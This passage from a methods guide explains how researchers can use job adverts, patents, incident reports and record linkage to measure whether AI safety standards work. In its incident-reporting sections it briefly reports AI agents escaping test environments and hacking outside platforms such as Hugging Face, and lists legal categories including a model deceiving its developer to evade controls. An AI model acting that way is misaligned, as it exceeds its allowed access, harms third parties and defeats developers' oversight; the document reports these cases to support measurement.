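A company that starts testing every model for dangerous capabilities to meet a standard will probably need more testers, and it may advertise for them months before it releases a model. It may also apply to patent something its engineers invent in the process, such as software that automatically attacks a model to find its faults. Job adverts and patents are a useful check on safety documents because companies write them for other readers. An advert that misdescribes the work will attract the wrong applicants, and a patent application that leaves out how the invention works can fail.

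A company can improve its practices without advertising a job or filing a patent. For example, a standard could change how a company tests its models without leading to new job postings if the company retrains its existing staff, pays an outside firm to run the tests or leaves much of the work to AI.

### Where job advert data come from

Lightcast, a labour market data company, collects job adverts from employers' websites, government sources, job boards and other aggregators, often daily. Its software extracts the employer, job title, location, pay and required skills from each advert. Layla O'Kane of Lightcast describes the method in a chapter of *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell, 2025), a collection of workshop papers. Indeed and LinkedIn hold data on the adverts on their own sites, and public employment services, such as Germany's Federal Employment Agency, keep databases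 of vacancies.

The same job often appears in several places. A developer might advertise one red-teaming job on its own website, on LinkedIn and on two job boards, while a recruiter posts a reworded version elsewhere. Data companies typically remove duplicates by comparing the employer, title, location, text and date, and keeping one advert from each group that seems to match. The software may miss the recruiter's version and count the job twice, or merge two real vacancies that have the same text. Researchers should ask the data company whether its matching rule changed during the study period, since a change that removed more adverts would look like a fall in hiring.

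O'Kane notes that employers in information technology are likely to advertise online, whereas shops may rely on a sign in the window. Job-posting data should therefore cover AI developers fairly well, although some developers may fill their most senior safety jobs through personal contacts. The data are expensive, but a researcher studying ten frontier developers can avoid buying them by saving the companies' careers pages every week and reading all the adverts.

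### Adverts, profiles and payroll records

A job advert doesn't establish whom a firm hired or what work they did. The employer may cancel the job, fill it internally or hire five people, and a new tester may spend the first year handling customer complaints. Two other kinds of record are better evidence of who works at a firm, but they contain less about the work.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out | Usual delay |
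|---|---|---|---|
| Job advert | The duties and skills a firm is looking for | Whether anyone got the job | Days |
| Online profile | A person's employer, job title and earlier jobs, as the person describes them | People without a profile, and the duties behind a vague title | Months, if the person is slow to update it |
| Payroll report to a US state | Who was on the payroll in a quarter, and their earnings | Usually the job title and duties | Months |

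Profiles include past jobs, so a researcher who starts in 2026 can estimate how many people worked on safety at a developer in 2022. But people choose their own job titles and can change old ones, so someone who was a "data scientist" in 2022 may now call the same job "AI evaluation". O'Kane also warns that academics are less likely than sales staff or chief executives to have an online profile, which matters because much safety research happens near universities.

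US employers report wages to state unemployment insurance agencies every quarter. In another chapter of Orrell's collection, Adam Leonard explains how the Texas Workforce Commission uses these records to measure hiring. It counts a new connection when an employer's report lists someone who was absent from its previous two reports, then checks whether the person stays for at least two more quarters. Researchers with access to such records could apply the same rule to an AI developer.

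They would still need another source for what the person does. When the commission traced teachers who had left the profession, it found that many still worked in education, but it had to go back to the state's education agency to learn that most had moved into more senior roles. Payroll data are also a poor way to find AI companies. Leonard found only 298 new employers in Texas, with 1,021 workers, that gave AI as their main business between January 2020 and January 2024. Many of the biggest companies in AI are older ones that have added it to their existing business.

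### How many safety jobs employers advertise

The best-known recent figures are in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Its Lightcast data show that 2.56 per cent of US job adverts in 2025 asked for at least one AI skill. Only 0.05 per cent, or about one in 50 of those AI adverts, asked for a skill in the group "AI ethics, governance, and regulations".

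According to the report, California had 170,881 AI adverts, or 17.2 per cent of the US total, so there were about 995,000 across the country. Roughly 19,000 of them mentioned ethics, governance or regulation, but the published share is rounded, so the true number could be about 2,000 higher or lower.

These adverts list a skill, but the jobs themselves may not be safety jobs. A marketing manager who must know the company's AI policy could count. The figure may also miss many testers, because a list of Lightcast's AI skills in O'Kane's chapter has "Machine Learning Model Monitoring and Evaluation" and "Adversarial Machine Learning" (the study of attacks on models) under machine learning. The same list includes "Screen Reader" and "Interactive Kiosk", so even the total of AI jobs includes some that have little to do with building models.

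The apparent rapid growth since an earlier count is unreliable because the two figures are not comparable. O'Kane reports that 0.5 per cent of US adverts for AI workers mentioned ethical AI, in research that Lightcast published with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The share was below 2 per cent in all 14 countries studied. The researchers searched for terms such as "responsible AI" and "AI ethics", whereas the newer figure covers a wider group of skills. Lightcast also revises its list of AI skills every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*. To measure a trend, a researcher needs to apply one list to every year's adverts.

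Another figure from the AI Index is easy to misread. The summary of its chapter on responsible AI states that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025. The figure comes from a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, which asked which part of an organisation had the main responsibility for AI governance. The share of organisations that named dedicated AI governance roles rose from 14 to 17 per cent. This doesn't show how many people had such jobs or how many jobs employers advertised.

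Searching job titles alone will undercount governance work. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) examined LinkedIn adverts for privacy jobs and found that more than half mentioned AI. Employers often added AI governance to an existing privacy role, although some also advertised dedicated governance jobs. A company could therefore meet a standard's requirement for a responsible person by expanding its privacy officer's duties, and a search for "AI governance manager" would miss the change.

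### Counting the jobs in a sample

Researchers who want to measure one standard's effect will usually have to define the jobs themselves. The definitions should be narrow enough that two people reading the same advert would mostly agree:

| Kind of job | Count an advert if the main duties include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Finding ways to make AI models less likely to cause harm | Workplace safety |
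| Evaluation | Testing what a model can do or how it fails | Testing whether a model raises sales |
| Red-teaming | Attacking AI models to find their faults | Attacking ordinary computer networks |
| Governance | Writing or checking the firm's internal rules for AI | Lobbying on AI laws |

It also helps to record whether the job concerns AI that the firm develops or AI that it buys. A bank hiring someone to supervise a purchased chatbot is quite different from a developer hiring a biologist to test a new model. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI in firms and argues that such studies rarely state whether their data record adopting AI, using it or innovating with it.

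Suppose a researcher searches 10,000 adverts for AI jobs for phrases such as "red team", "model evaluation" and "AI safety". The search flags 300 adverts. The researcher reads them all and finds that 180, or 60 per cent, are for safety jobs. The other 120 might include network security jobs that mention red teams, or non-safety jobs, such as accounting, at a developer that ends every advert with a paragraph about its mission to build safe AI.

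The search will also have missed some safety jobs among the 9,700 adverts it did not flag. The researcher reads a random 500 of these and finds two safety jobs, a rate of 0.4 per cent. At that rate, there would be about 39 missed jobs in all 9,700. The estimate is therefore 180 + 39 = 219 safety jobs, or 2.2 per cent of the full sample.

The 180 is fairly solid because the researcher read every flagged advert, but the 39 depends on only two finds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for two finds in 500 is about 0.05 to 1.4 per cent, or 5 to 140 missed jobs. The total could therefore be between 185 and 320, or 1.8 to 3.2 per cent of the adverts. If the estimate rose to 2.7 per cent the year after a standard appeared, the researcher could not rule out chance as the explanation.

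Reading more of the unflagged adverts narrows the interval. If the researcher read 2,000 and found eight safety jobs, the rate would still be 0.4 per cent, but the interval would shrink to between 17 and 76 missed jobs. Concentrating on near misses, such as unflagged adverts that contain "risk" or "evaluation", and reading a smaller sample of the rest is often more efficient.

Many of the jobs that a simple search misses will be ones whose adverts only imply the duties. In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, a study of 14 million Chinese job adverts, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) show that such a search finds three skills in an advert that asks for Python and R for data analysis, but only one in an advert that asks for "relevant software", even if the jobs are the same. They trained a language model to match each sentence to a standard list of 13,939 skills. Such a model can catch an advert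 for someone to "find out how our systems break", but researchers would still need to check samples by hand.

Researchers should repeat the checks every year, because the phrases used to flag adverts can become more common without any increase in safety jobs. If the number of flagged adverts rises from 300 to 400 while the share that are actually for safety jobs falls from 60 to 45 per cent, the number of safety jobs is still 180.

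A job advert is easiest to link to a standard when it mentions the standard by name. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 36 per cent of respondents named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible AI practices, and 33 per cent named the NIST framework. If the influence is real, some of the firms' adverts for compliance staff should also mention ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework.

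### An experiment with German tax advisers

Researchers can also link job adverts to what particular firms say they plan to do. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, did this with tax advisers in Germany. They invited every adviser on the official register to take a survey between November 2024 and April 2025, and kept 1,736 responses after cleaning the data. The experiment was about automation, but the method would also suit a study of a safety standard.

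The survey first asked advisers what share of the work in four tax occupations a computer could already do. It then randomly assigned each adviser to one of four groups. Three groups saw expert estimates for some or all of the occupations, and the fourth saw only their own answers. Most advisers had guessed too low. The experts' figure for tax clerks, for example, was 100 per cent. Because assignment was random, later differences between the groups should reflect the effect of seeing the estimates.

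Nearly all respondents agreed to let the researchers link their answers to other data. Brüll and colleagues used names and addresses to find the firms in Germany's largest collection of job vacancies, and checked whether each firm had advertised a job between April and August 2025. The Federal Employment Agency runs the collection, which draws on several job platforms.

The information raised the share of firms planning to adopt AI tools by 9.4 percentage points, from 71 per cent. It had almost no measurable effect on job adverts. The share of firms that posted a vacancy changed by an estimated 0.15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.50.

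The information did not change the advisers' hiring plans either, so the gap is between planning to use AI and advertising for staff. Similarly, a firm that tells a survey it will adopt an AI standard may be sincere and still advertise no new jobs. Training is one likely reason. The information raised the share of firms planning further training by about 5 points, from 76 per cent, and advisers also expected more quality assurance and compliance work, which existing employees may have been due to take on.

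The result on adverts is less conclusive than it looks. Only 1.3 per cent of firms would have posted a vacancy without the information, so an effect of 0.50 percentage points, the top of the confidence interval, would be an increase of more than a third. Four months is also a short time for these firms, because their median size was nine employees and their hiring plans in the survey covered three years. Large AI developers advertise constantly, which would help a study of AI developers, but such a study would have far fewer firms.

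### What patent records show, and when

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from filing. In return, the owner has to explain publicly how the invention works. The application contains this explanation, the names of the inventors, and claims that define what the owner wants to protect. An examiner at the patent office then searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether the invention is new and not obvious, which often takes several years.

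Most patent offices publish an application 18 months after its first filing date, whether or not they have granted the patent. Some applications appear earlier, and an applicant who files only in the United States can ask the office to keep the application secret unless it grants the patent. Someone searching in December 2026 can therefore see most applications first filed up to about June 2025. The final text of the EU's code of practice came out that July, so patents cannot yet show a response to it. Any chart of patent filings will also show too few for the most recent year or two, which a researcher could mistake for a decline in invention.

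Patent offices assign each application one or more codes from the International Patent Classification or a more detailed version of it. The codes for AI mostly describe techniques, such as neural networks. Chen and colleagues identified AI patents by their codes for machine learning, neural networks, computer vision and language processing. They calculated each firm's patent stock, in which older patents lose 15 per cent of their weight every year. A firm with a stock of 100 last year and 20 new patents this year has a stock of 0.85 × 100 + 20 = 105 this year. The stock suited their aim of measuring how capable a firm is in AI. Counting new applications each year is a better way to see whether a standard changed what a firm invents, because a large stock changes little when new applications rise or fall.

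Applications are also a better measure than granted patents, because the number of patents a firm is granted depends partly on which examiners it gets. Chen and colleagues found that some Chinese examiners grant patents more readily than others, and used this variation to estimate the effects of AI patents. Companies often file the same invention in several countries, so researchers should group these applications and count the invention once.

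The AI patent codes describe techniques, so a count of safety patents has to rely on the patents' text. A researcher could search all AI patents for phrases about testing, watermarking or harmful outputs, then check samples of the matches and non-matches by hand, as with job adverts. A search for "safety" will mostly return patents on self-driving cars and factory robots. The total will depend heavily on whether the definition of safety includes privacy tools and spam filters, so the researcher should also report counts by type of invention.

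### Which safety work companies patent

Watermarking methods are well suited to patenting. An AI watermark is a hidden pattern in generated text, images or sound that lets software recognise them later. The method is a technical invention that a company can sell or license, and the company has some chance of spotting a rival's copy by examining the rival's products. Testing tools that a company sells to others are suited to patenting for the same reasons. If a standard required watermarks, a rise in watermarking patents a couple of years later would be reasonable evidence that companies had worked on the problem, though the rise could also be a response to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form.

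Internal procedures, such as a rule that three managers must approve a risky release, are usually hard to patent because many countries restrict patents on ways of running a business. A company could also hardly tell whether a rival had copied the rule, so it is cheaper to keep the procedure secret.

Researchers at AI companies also publish many of their testing methods as papers or free software, which helps their reputations and lets others check the work. Publication can prevent anyone from patenting the method later. A developer that gives away its best tests would therefore appear less inventive in patent data than one that files patents and never uses them. A study of testing should count papers and software releases alongside patents.

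Patent filings can also rise before a standard appears, because companies' engineers may sit on the committee drafting it and patent a technique while arguing that the standard should require it. An early rise might therefore mean that the standard followed the companies' inventions.

### Other reasons for a rise

The simplest alternative explanation for a rise in safety job adverts or patents is that the firm grew. A developer that doubles its staff will probably advertise more safety jobs, even if safety remains the same share of its work, and it may also file more patents. According to the introduction to Orrell's collection, the economist Lee Branstetter has noted that firms filing AI patents often increase their employment and output significantly. Researchers can allow for growth by measuring safety adverts as a share of a firm's technical job adverts, or by comparing safety jobs with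 jobs the standard doesn't affect.

Staff turnover has a similar effect. A safety team of 20 that loses six people a year has to hire six to stay the same size. If ten leave after a dispute with management, adverts will rise while the firm's ability to test its models falls. Profiles can help because they show departures as well as arrivals.

Companies may also change how they write adverts. O'Kane points out that employers may add AI skills because of hype. They could also add "responsible AI" because applicants like it. Chen and colleagues found that Chinese firms with more AI patents listed more skills and used fewer vague phrases. A developer's adverts could therefore mention more safety duties simply because the firm has become better at describing its work. AI writing tools may have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiles and Horton in which firms that received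 AI-written drafts posted more jobs but gave less informative descriptions.

AI is also changing how many people companies want to hire. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) studied 34.8 million US job adverts from listed companies. It estimated each company's exposure to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, from how closely the company's share price had followed growth in agent use. After Anthropic released a much more capable coding agent in September 2025, growth in adverts over six months was 4.7 per cent lower for companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The difference was concentrated in less senior jobs.

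This can distort the share of safety jobs. If a firm keeps advertising 20 safety jobs a year while its other adverts fall from 980 to 735, the share rises from 2 to 2.6 per cent without any extra hiring for safety. The problem is worse if AI takes over the safety work. A developer could give routine tests to agents, run ten times as many and stop hiring junior testers. A fall in safety adverts might then mean less testing or much more of it, and researchers would need the developer's model reports or test logs to find out which.

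## Incident reports

Incident reports are evidence of the harm that happens despite a firm's efforts to prevent it, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's suicide or an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. Safety documents, job adverts and patents are evidence only of those efforts, so researchers also need incident reports to judge whether a standard reduced harm. But nobody has a complete list of incidents, and a partial list can grow while harm is falling.

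The lists also define incidents differently, so two researchers can count different things under the same name. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the word both for events that caused harm and for near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for events that involve actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm.

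### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms, mostly from the press. Anyone can submit one, and editors decide what to include. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, ending with number 1,618. An earlier roundup by Atherton listed 108 for the three months to January.

That is a rise of 37 per cent, but Atherton warns against treating clusters in the database as measures of how often harm occurs. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases that had received little attention abroad, and added a group of them. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals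 for past years keep changing because editors add old cases. Researchers should count incidents by the date they happened and expect the count for the most recent year to be too low.

Many incident report titles name a product, such as ChatGPT or Waymo's robotaxis. But in deepfake scams, often nobody knows which tool the scammers used. A title may also name the firm that used the AI instead of the one that built it, as with a KPMG report that allegedly contained invented citations. Both problems make it harder to connect incidents to developers.

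Most of the incidents also have little to do with testing frontier models. Scams, political manipulation and sexual imagery account for 64 of the 148. Only 11 are in the group for AI agents and cybersecurity, probably the closest to what a test for dangerous capabilities should prevent, so a testing standard could work well without changing the database's total much.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically collects AI-related stories from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, then uses language models to identify those that describe an incident or a hazard. In early December 2026, it listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, roughly 12 times the AI Incident Database's total in July. Its summaries include company names when the news stories do.

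The monitor's definition of a hazard is very broad. Its entries for 1 December include a warning that AI could crash the value of property and gold, and a plan to put an AI data centre in orbit. One entry labelled an incident partly concerns a test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. If a standard led developers to run and publish more such tests, the monitor might record more incidents.

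Its totals have other problems too. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story may count twice. The methodology page gives two different daily averages, about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and about 30 in another.

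### Reports that laws require

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since 1 January 2026. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
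- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk

A California State Assembly analysis of the bill described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law, as published on the legal website CounselStack, requires the reporting form to ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers and members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential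 portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Outsiders cannot request the reports, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The office must instead produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news site CalMatters, points out that the public will not learn which models were involved. The office may send individual reports to other state agencies and the federal government, so a researcher working with one of these bodies might see more.

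The first summary may list very few incidents. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and it recommended wider incident reporting. If the state lowers the threshold, the count will jump, and only a separate count under the old threshold would show whether incidents had become more common.

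The count could also fall for a purely legal reason. The office may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's, even if the federal rule does not require reports to California. The state's count could then omit incidents at developers that chose to follow the federal rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the Act closer to SB 53 and let the state's Department of Financial Services write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Reports must contain the same four items as in California, but the deadline is 72 hours, as Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty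 for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law that also covers incident reporting, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three states.

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The rules that define standalone high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, so these reports are unlikely to become numerous before then.

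Providers of the general-purpose models with the most serious risks already have a separate duty to report incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU code of practice sets deadlines for its signatories, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory might therefore have to tell the Commission about a hack that California's law does not cover. The EU AI Act does not require authorities to publish these reports.

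| Duty | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, for imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 in practice for standalone systems |
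| EU, general-purpose models with the most serious risks | Providers to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

No official count of reports under any of these laws appears to be public yet.

### Voluntary sharing

AI companies know more about their own failures than journalists or regulators do, but they have a strong reason not to disclose them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, writes that companies and governments have not shared their own incident data as he had hoped. Companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes.

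In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to privately exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. No such scheme appears to publish how many reports its members exchange or which developers the reports concern. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would define types of AI incident and begin with voluntary reporting to the federal government.

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries and found that few systems both help people learn from failures and hold companies responsible for them. If the regulator that receives voluntary reports can also impose fines, companies may stop reporting. A drop in reports after a large fine is therefore weak evidence that the fine made AI safer.

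### Why reports can rise when incidents fall

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that are reported. Suppose a standard requires developers to monitor their models after release. Incidents fall from 100 to 70 a year, but developers notice more of them, and the share reported rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Reports then rise from 20 to 28. Someone who looked only at the reports would think incidents had risen by 40 per cent, when they had fallen by 30 per cent. In this example, reports rise whenever the new share reported is above about 29 per cent (20 ÷ 70).

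Incident counts are especially hard to interpret for AI safety standards because many standards require firms both to prevent incidents and to look for them. A firm that complies fully may report more incidents than a firm that ignores the standard.

A change in reporting rules can multiply the number of incident reports without a matching rise in danger, as happened in Danish air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept reports confidential and protected most people from punishment for mistakes they reported themselves. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system.

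Reporting can also become nearly complete. Wei and Heim describe a 2015 study by Dolbeer, who estimated that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was receiving reports of 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent that the FAA had also received from others. Better reporting alone can raise the count by only about a tenth when 91 per cent of incidents are already reported, but it could raise the count fivefold when only 20 per cent are. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI incidents, so researchers cannot tell how much better reporting could raise the count.

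### Allowing for growth in use

The same number of incidents means a lower incident rate if people use AI more. If a chatbot causes 100 incidents in 10 million conversations one year and 100 in 100 million the next, the rate has fallen from 10 per million to one per million. The people affected by those incidents are no better off, but each conversation is safer on average.

The best unit depends on the product. Miles driven suit robotaxis, and completed tasks or hours of operation may suit AI agents. AI developers seldom publish such figures for each model, so outsiders may have to use rough substitutes, such as weekly users. If most of the growth in use comes from pupils asking for homework help, the average rate may fall even though the model is as dangerous as before for someone in a mental health crisis. Separate rates for different uses would reveal this.

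The OECD compares the number of AI incidents with the total amount of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of AI-related news events was stable. The monitor's home page now describes the share as falling. Comparing incidents with news usefully adjusts for media interest in AI, but the amount of news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. For example, a month of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

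The number of incidents per use can also change from year to year for reasons other than a standard. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicts that serious incidents will become more frequent as models become more capable, so the rate could rise even if a standard works.

### Severe events, near misses and delays

Deaths and major disruptions are harder to hide than small failures because police, courts, hospitals and journalists make their own records of them, so the share that gets reported should change less over time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that can help find such cases by using language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by severity, among other things. But severe events are rare, and if a group of firms averages three a year, there is about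 a 20 per cent chance of seeing one or none in a given year by luck alone. People also dispute AI's part in many of them, especially suicides and violent crimes.

Near misses are more common than harmful incidents, so they can supply enough cases to study, but researchers should count the two separately. Near misses might rise because models are trying to escape their test environments more often, or because developers have become better at catching these attempts. If near misses rise while severe events fall, better detection is the more likely explanation. If both rise, the standard has probably not prevented enough harm to offset other changes.

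The time between discovering an incident and reporting it reflects developer practice more closely, because it depends partly on how well the firm handles incidents. SB 53 requires the reporting form to ask when the incident happened, but not when the developer discovered it, so California may not be able to calculate this delay unless it also asks for the discovery date. New York's 72-hour deadline could also distort the results, because a developer that prepares a report for New York may send it to California the same day. California's average delay would then fall in 2027 even if safety standards had no effect.

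### Estimating what two sources both miss

Researchers can estimate the total number of incidents from two incomplete lists by using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch probably contained about half of all the fish. For incidents, researchers multiply the number on the first list by the number on the second, then divide by the number that appear on both.

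The table uses the earlier example, in which incidents fell from 100 to 70, and adds a news database that includes half of each year's incidents.

| | Before the standard | After the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the regulator | 20 | 28 |
| Incidents in the news database | 50 | 35 |
| Incidents on both lists | 10 | 14 |
| Estimated total | 20 × 50 ÷ 10 = 100 | 28 × 35 ÷ 14 = 70 |
| Approximate 95 per cent confidence interval | 63 to 130 | 50 to 87 |

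The method recovers the fall that did not show up in the regulator's reports. But the confidence intervals overlap considerably, and with numbers this small the researcher could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

The estimate depends on five assumptions:

1. Both lists cover the same kind of incident, in the same places and period.
2. Every entry is a real incident.
3. Researchers can tell correctly which entries on the two lists describe the same incident.
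4. Being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other.
5. On at least one of the lists, every incident has the same chance of appearing.

The last two are the hardest to satisfy. A developer may file a report because of a news story, and a serious incident is more likely than a minor one to reach both the press and the regulator. Either would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If 16 incidents had appeared on both lists before the standard instead of 10, the estimate would have been about 63 instead of 100. Separate estimates for severe and minor incidents reduce the problem, and a third list can help reveal links between the other two. But no list will help count incidents inside a company that nobody outside could have noticed, unless the company reports them.

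The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair, since both depend on the press. A regulator's confidential reports and a news database would be a better pair, but outsiders cannot see the confidential reports to match them. California's emergency services office could make the comparison itself, after picking out the news reports that meet SB 53's definition. Because so few incidents qualify, the two lists might have none in common, and the formula would then divide by zero and give no estimate.

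## Linking records about the same firm

One AI developer can appear under a different name in every source. Google's parent company files its accounts with the US stock market regulator as Alphabet Inc. A subsidiary, Google Public Sector, sells to government agencies. Google LLC and a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, both own patents. Job adverts for AI researchers carry the brand Google DeepMind, while incident reports often mention only the product, Gemini. Matching records only on identical names would connect none of these.

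Record linkage, also called entity resolution, means deciding which records in different files refer to the same firm or person and joining them. It is easy when the files share an identifier, but most sources for a study of AI standards do not share one.

| Identifier | Where it appears | What it can be translated into |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Entity ID (US supplier number) | US contract records | The supplier's legal name and address, and usually its parent's ID; there is no public route to its tax number |
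| Employer Identification Number (US tax number) | Payroll and tax records; the cover of a listed company's annual report | The stock market filer number, for listed companies |
| Central Index Key (US stock market filer number) | Filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission | The tax number, through the annual report |
| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | Financial records and some company registers | The national company number, and often the parent's LEI |
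| National company number | Many UK and EU procurement notices; some certificates | The LEI, if the company has one |
| Name only | Most certificates, job adverts, safety documents and incident reports | Nothing, until someone matches the name |

The LEI is the most useful of these for international work. Trade Treasury Payments' *Switzerland connects national business register to global LEI framework* reports that the foundation behind the LEI has linked it to the Swiss company register, after doing the same with the Dutch and British registers. But companies mostly get an LEI to trade in financial markets, so a young AI developer may not have one. Stock tickers are a poor substitute because they change after mergers and rebranding, and two exchanges can use the same ticker for different companies, as UU Finance's *Identifiers & Data Linking* points out.

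### From names to links

When files share no identifier, researchers have to compare names, addresses and any other fields the files have in common. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on a large scale to link US patents to the Census Bureau's list of American employers. Much of the procedure would also work for certificates.

The first step was to clean the names in both files with the same rules. For example, "cooperative" and "co operative" both became "coop". Each name was also kept in several versions, including one without common words, one without spaces and one with only the first eight characters. Short versions catch more spelling variants but also match more companies that are unrelated. General Motors, General Mills and General Electric, for instance, have the same first eight characters, counting the space.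 Cleaning cannot match "Gemini" to "Google", so a study of AI developers also needs a handmade list linking brands and products to their companies.

The next problem is the number of comparisons, which Lane calculates in her NIST report. Two files of 25 rows each produce 625 possible pairs, and two files of a million rows each produce a trillion. Comparing a trillion pairs at a million a second would take more than 11 days.

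Researchers avoid comparing every pair of records by blocking, which means comparing only records that share a detail, such as the postcode area or the first letters of the name. If blocking divides two files of a million rows each into 10,000 matching groups, with 100 rows from each file in every group, each group produces 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. That makes 100 million pairs in total, instead of a trillion.

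Blocking also discards some true matches. In a companion paper on entity resolution, Lane notes that linking people by postcode or surname works less well for those who move often and for women who change their names when they marry. The same problem arises with firms that move or rebrand, and with a subsidiary that sells to the government from an office near Washington while its parent is in California. The usual remedy is to run several blocking rules and keep every pair that satisfies at least one.

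Each remaining pair then needs a score. The simplest scores count the letter changes needed to turn one name into the other. Probabilistic matching, based on a model by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, combines evidence from several fields. For each field, it compares how often the two records agree in true matches and in other pairs.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the pairs left after blocking is a true match, so the odds for any pair start at 1 to 999. Two records have nearly identical names, which happens in 90 per cent of true matches and 0.1 per cent of other pairs, so the odds are multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. Their cities also agree, which happens in 80 per cent of true matches and 5 per cent of other pairs, so the odds are multiplied again by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The odds are now 900 × 16 ÷ 999, or about 14.4 to 1, which is a 94 per cent chance that the records describe the same firm. If the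 cities had differed, the second multiplier would have been 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, and the chance would have been 16 per cent.

The researcher must choose a threshold above which to accept a pair. A high threshold improves precision, the share of accepted links that are right, while a low one improves recall, the share of true matches that the linkage finds. The best balance depends on the use. A published list of incidents by company needs very high precision, because a false link between a developer and a fatal incident could unfairly damage the developer's reputation. A regulator looking for firms to inspect might prefer high recall, because its staff will check each case.

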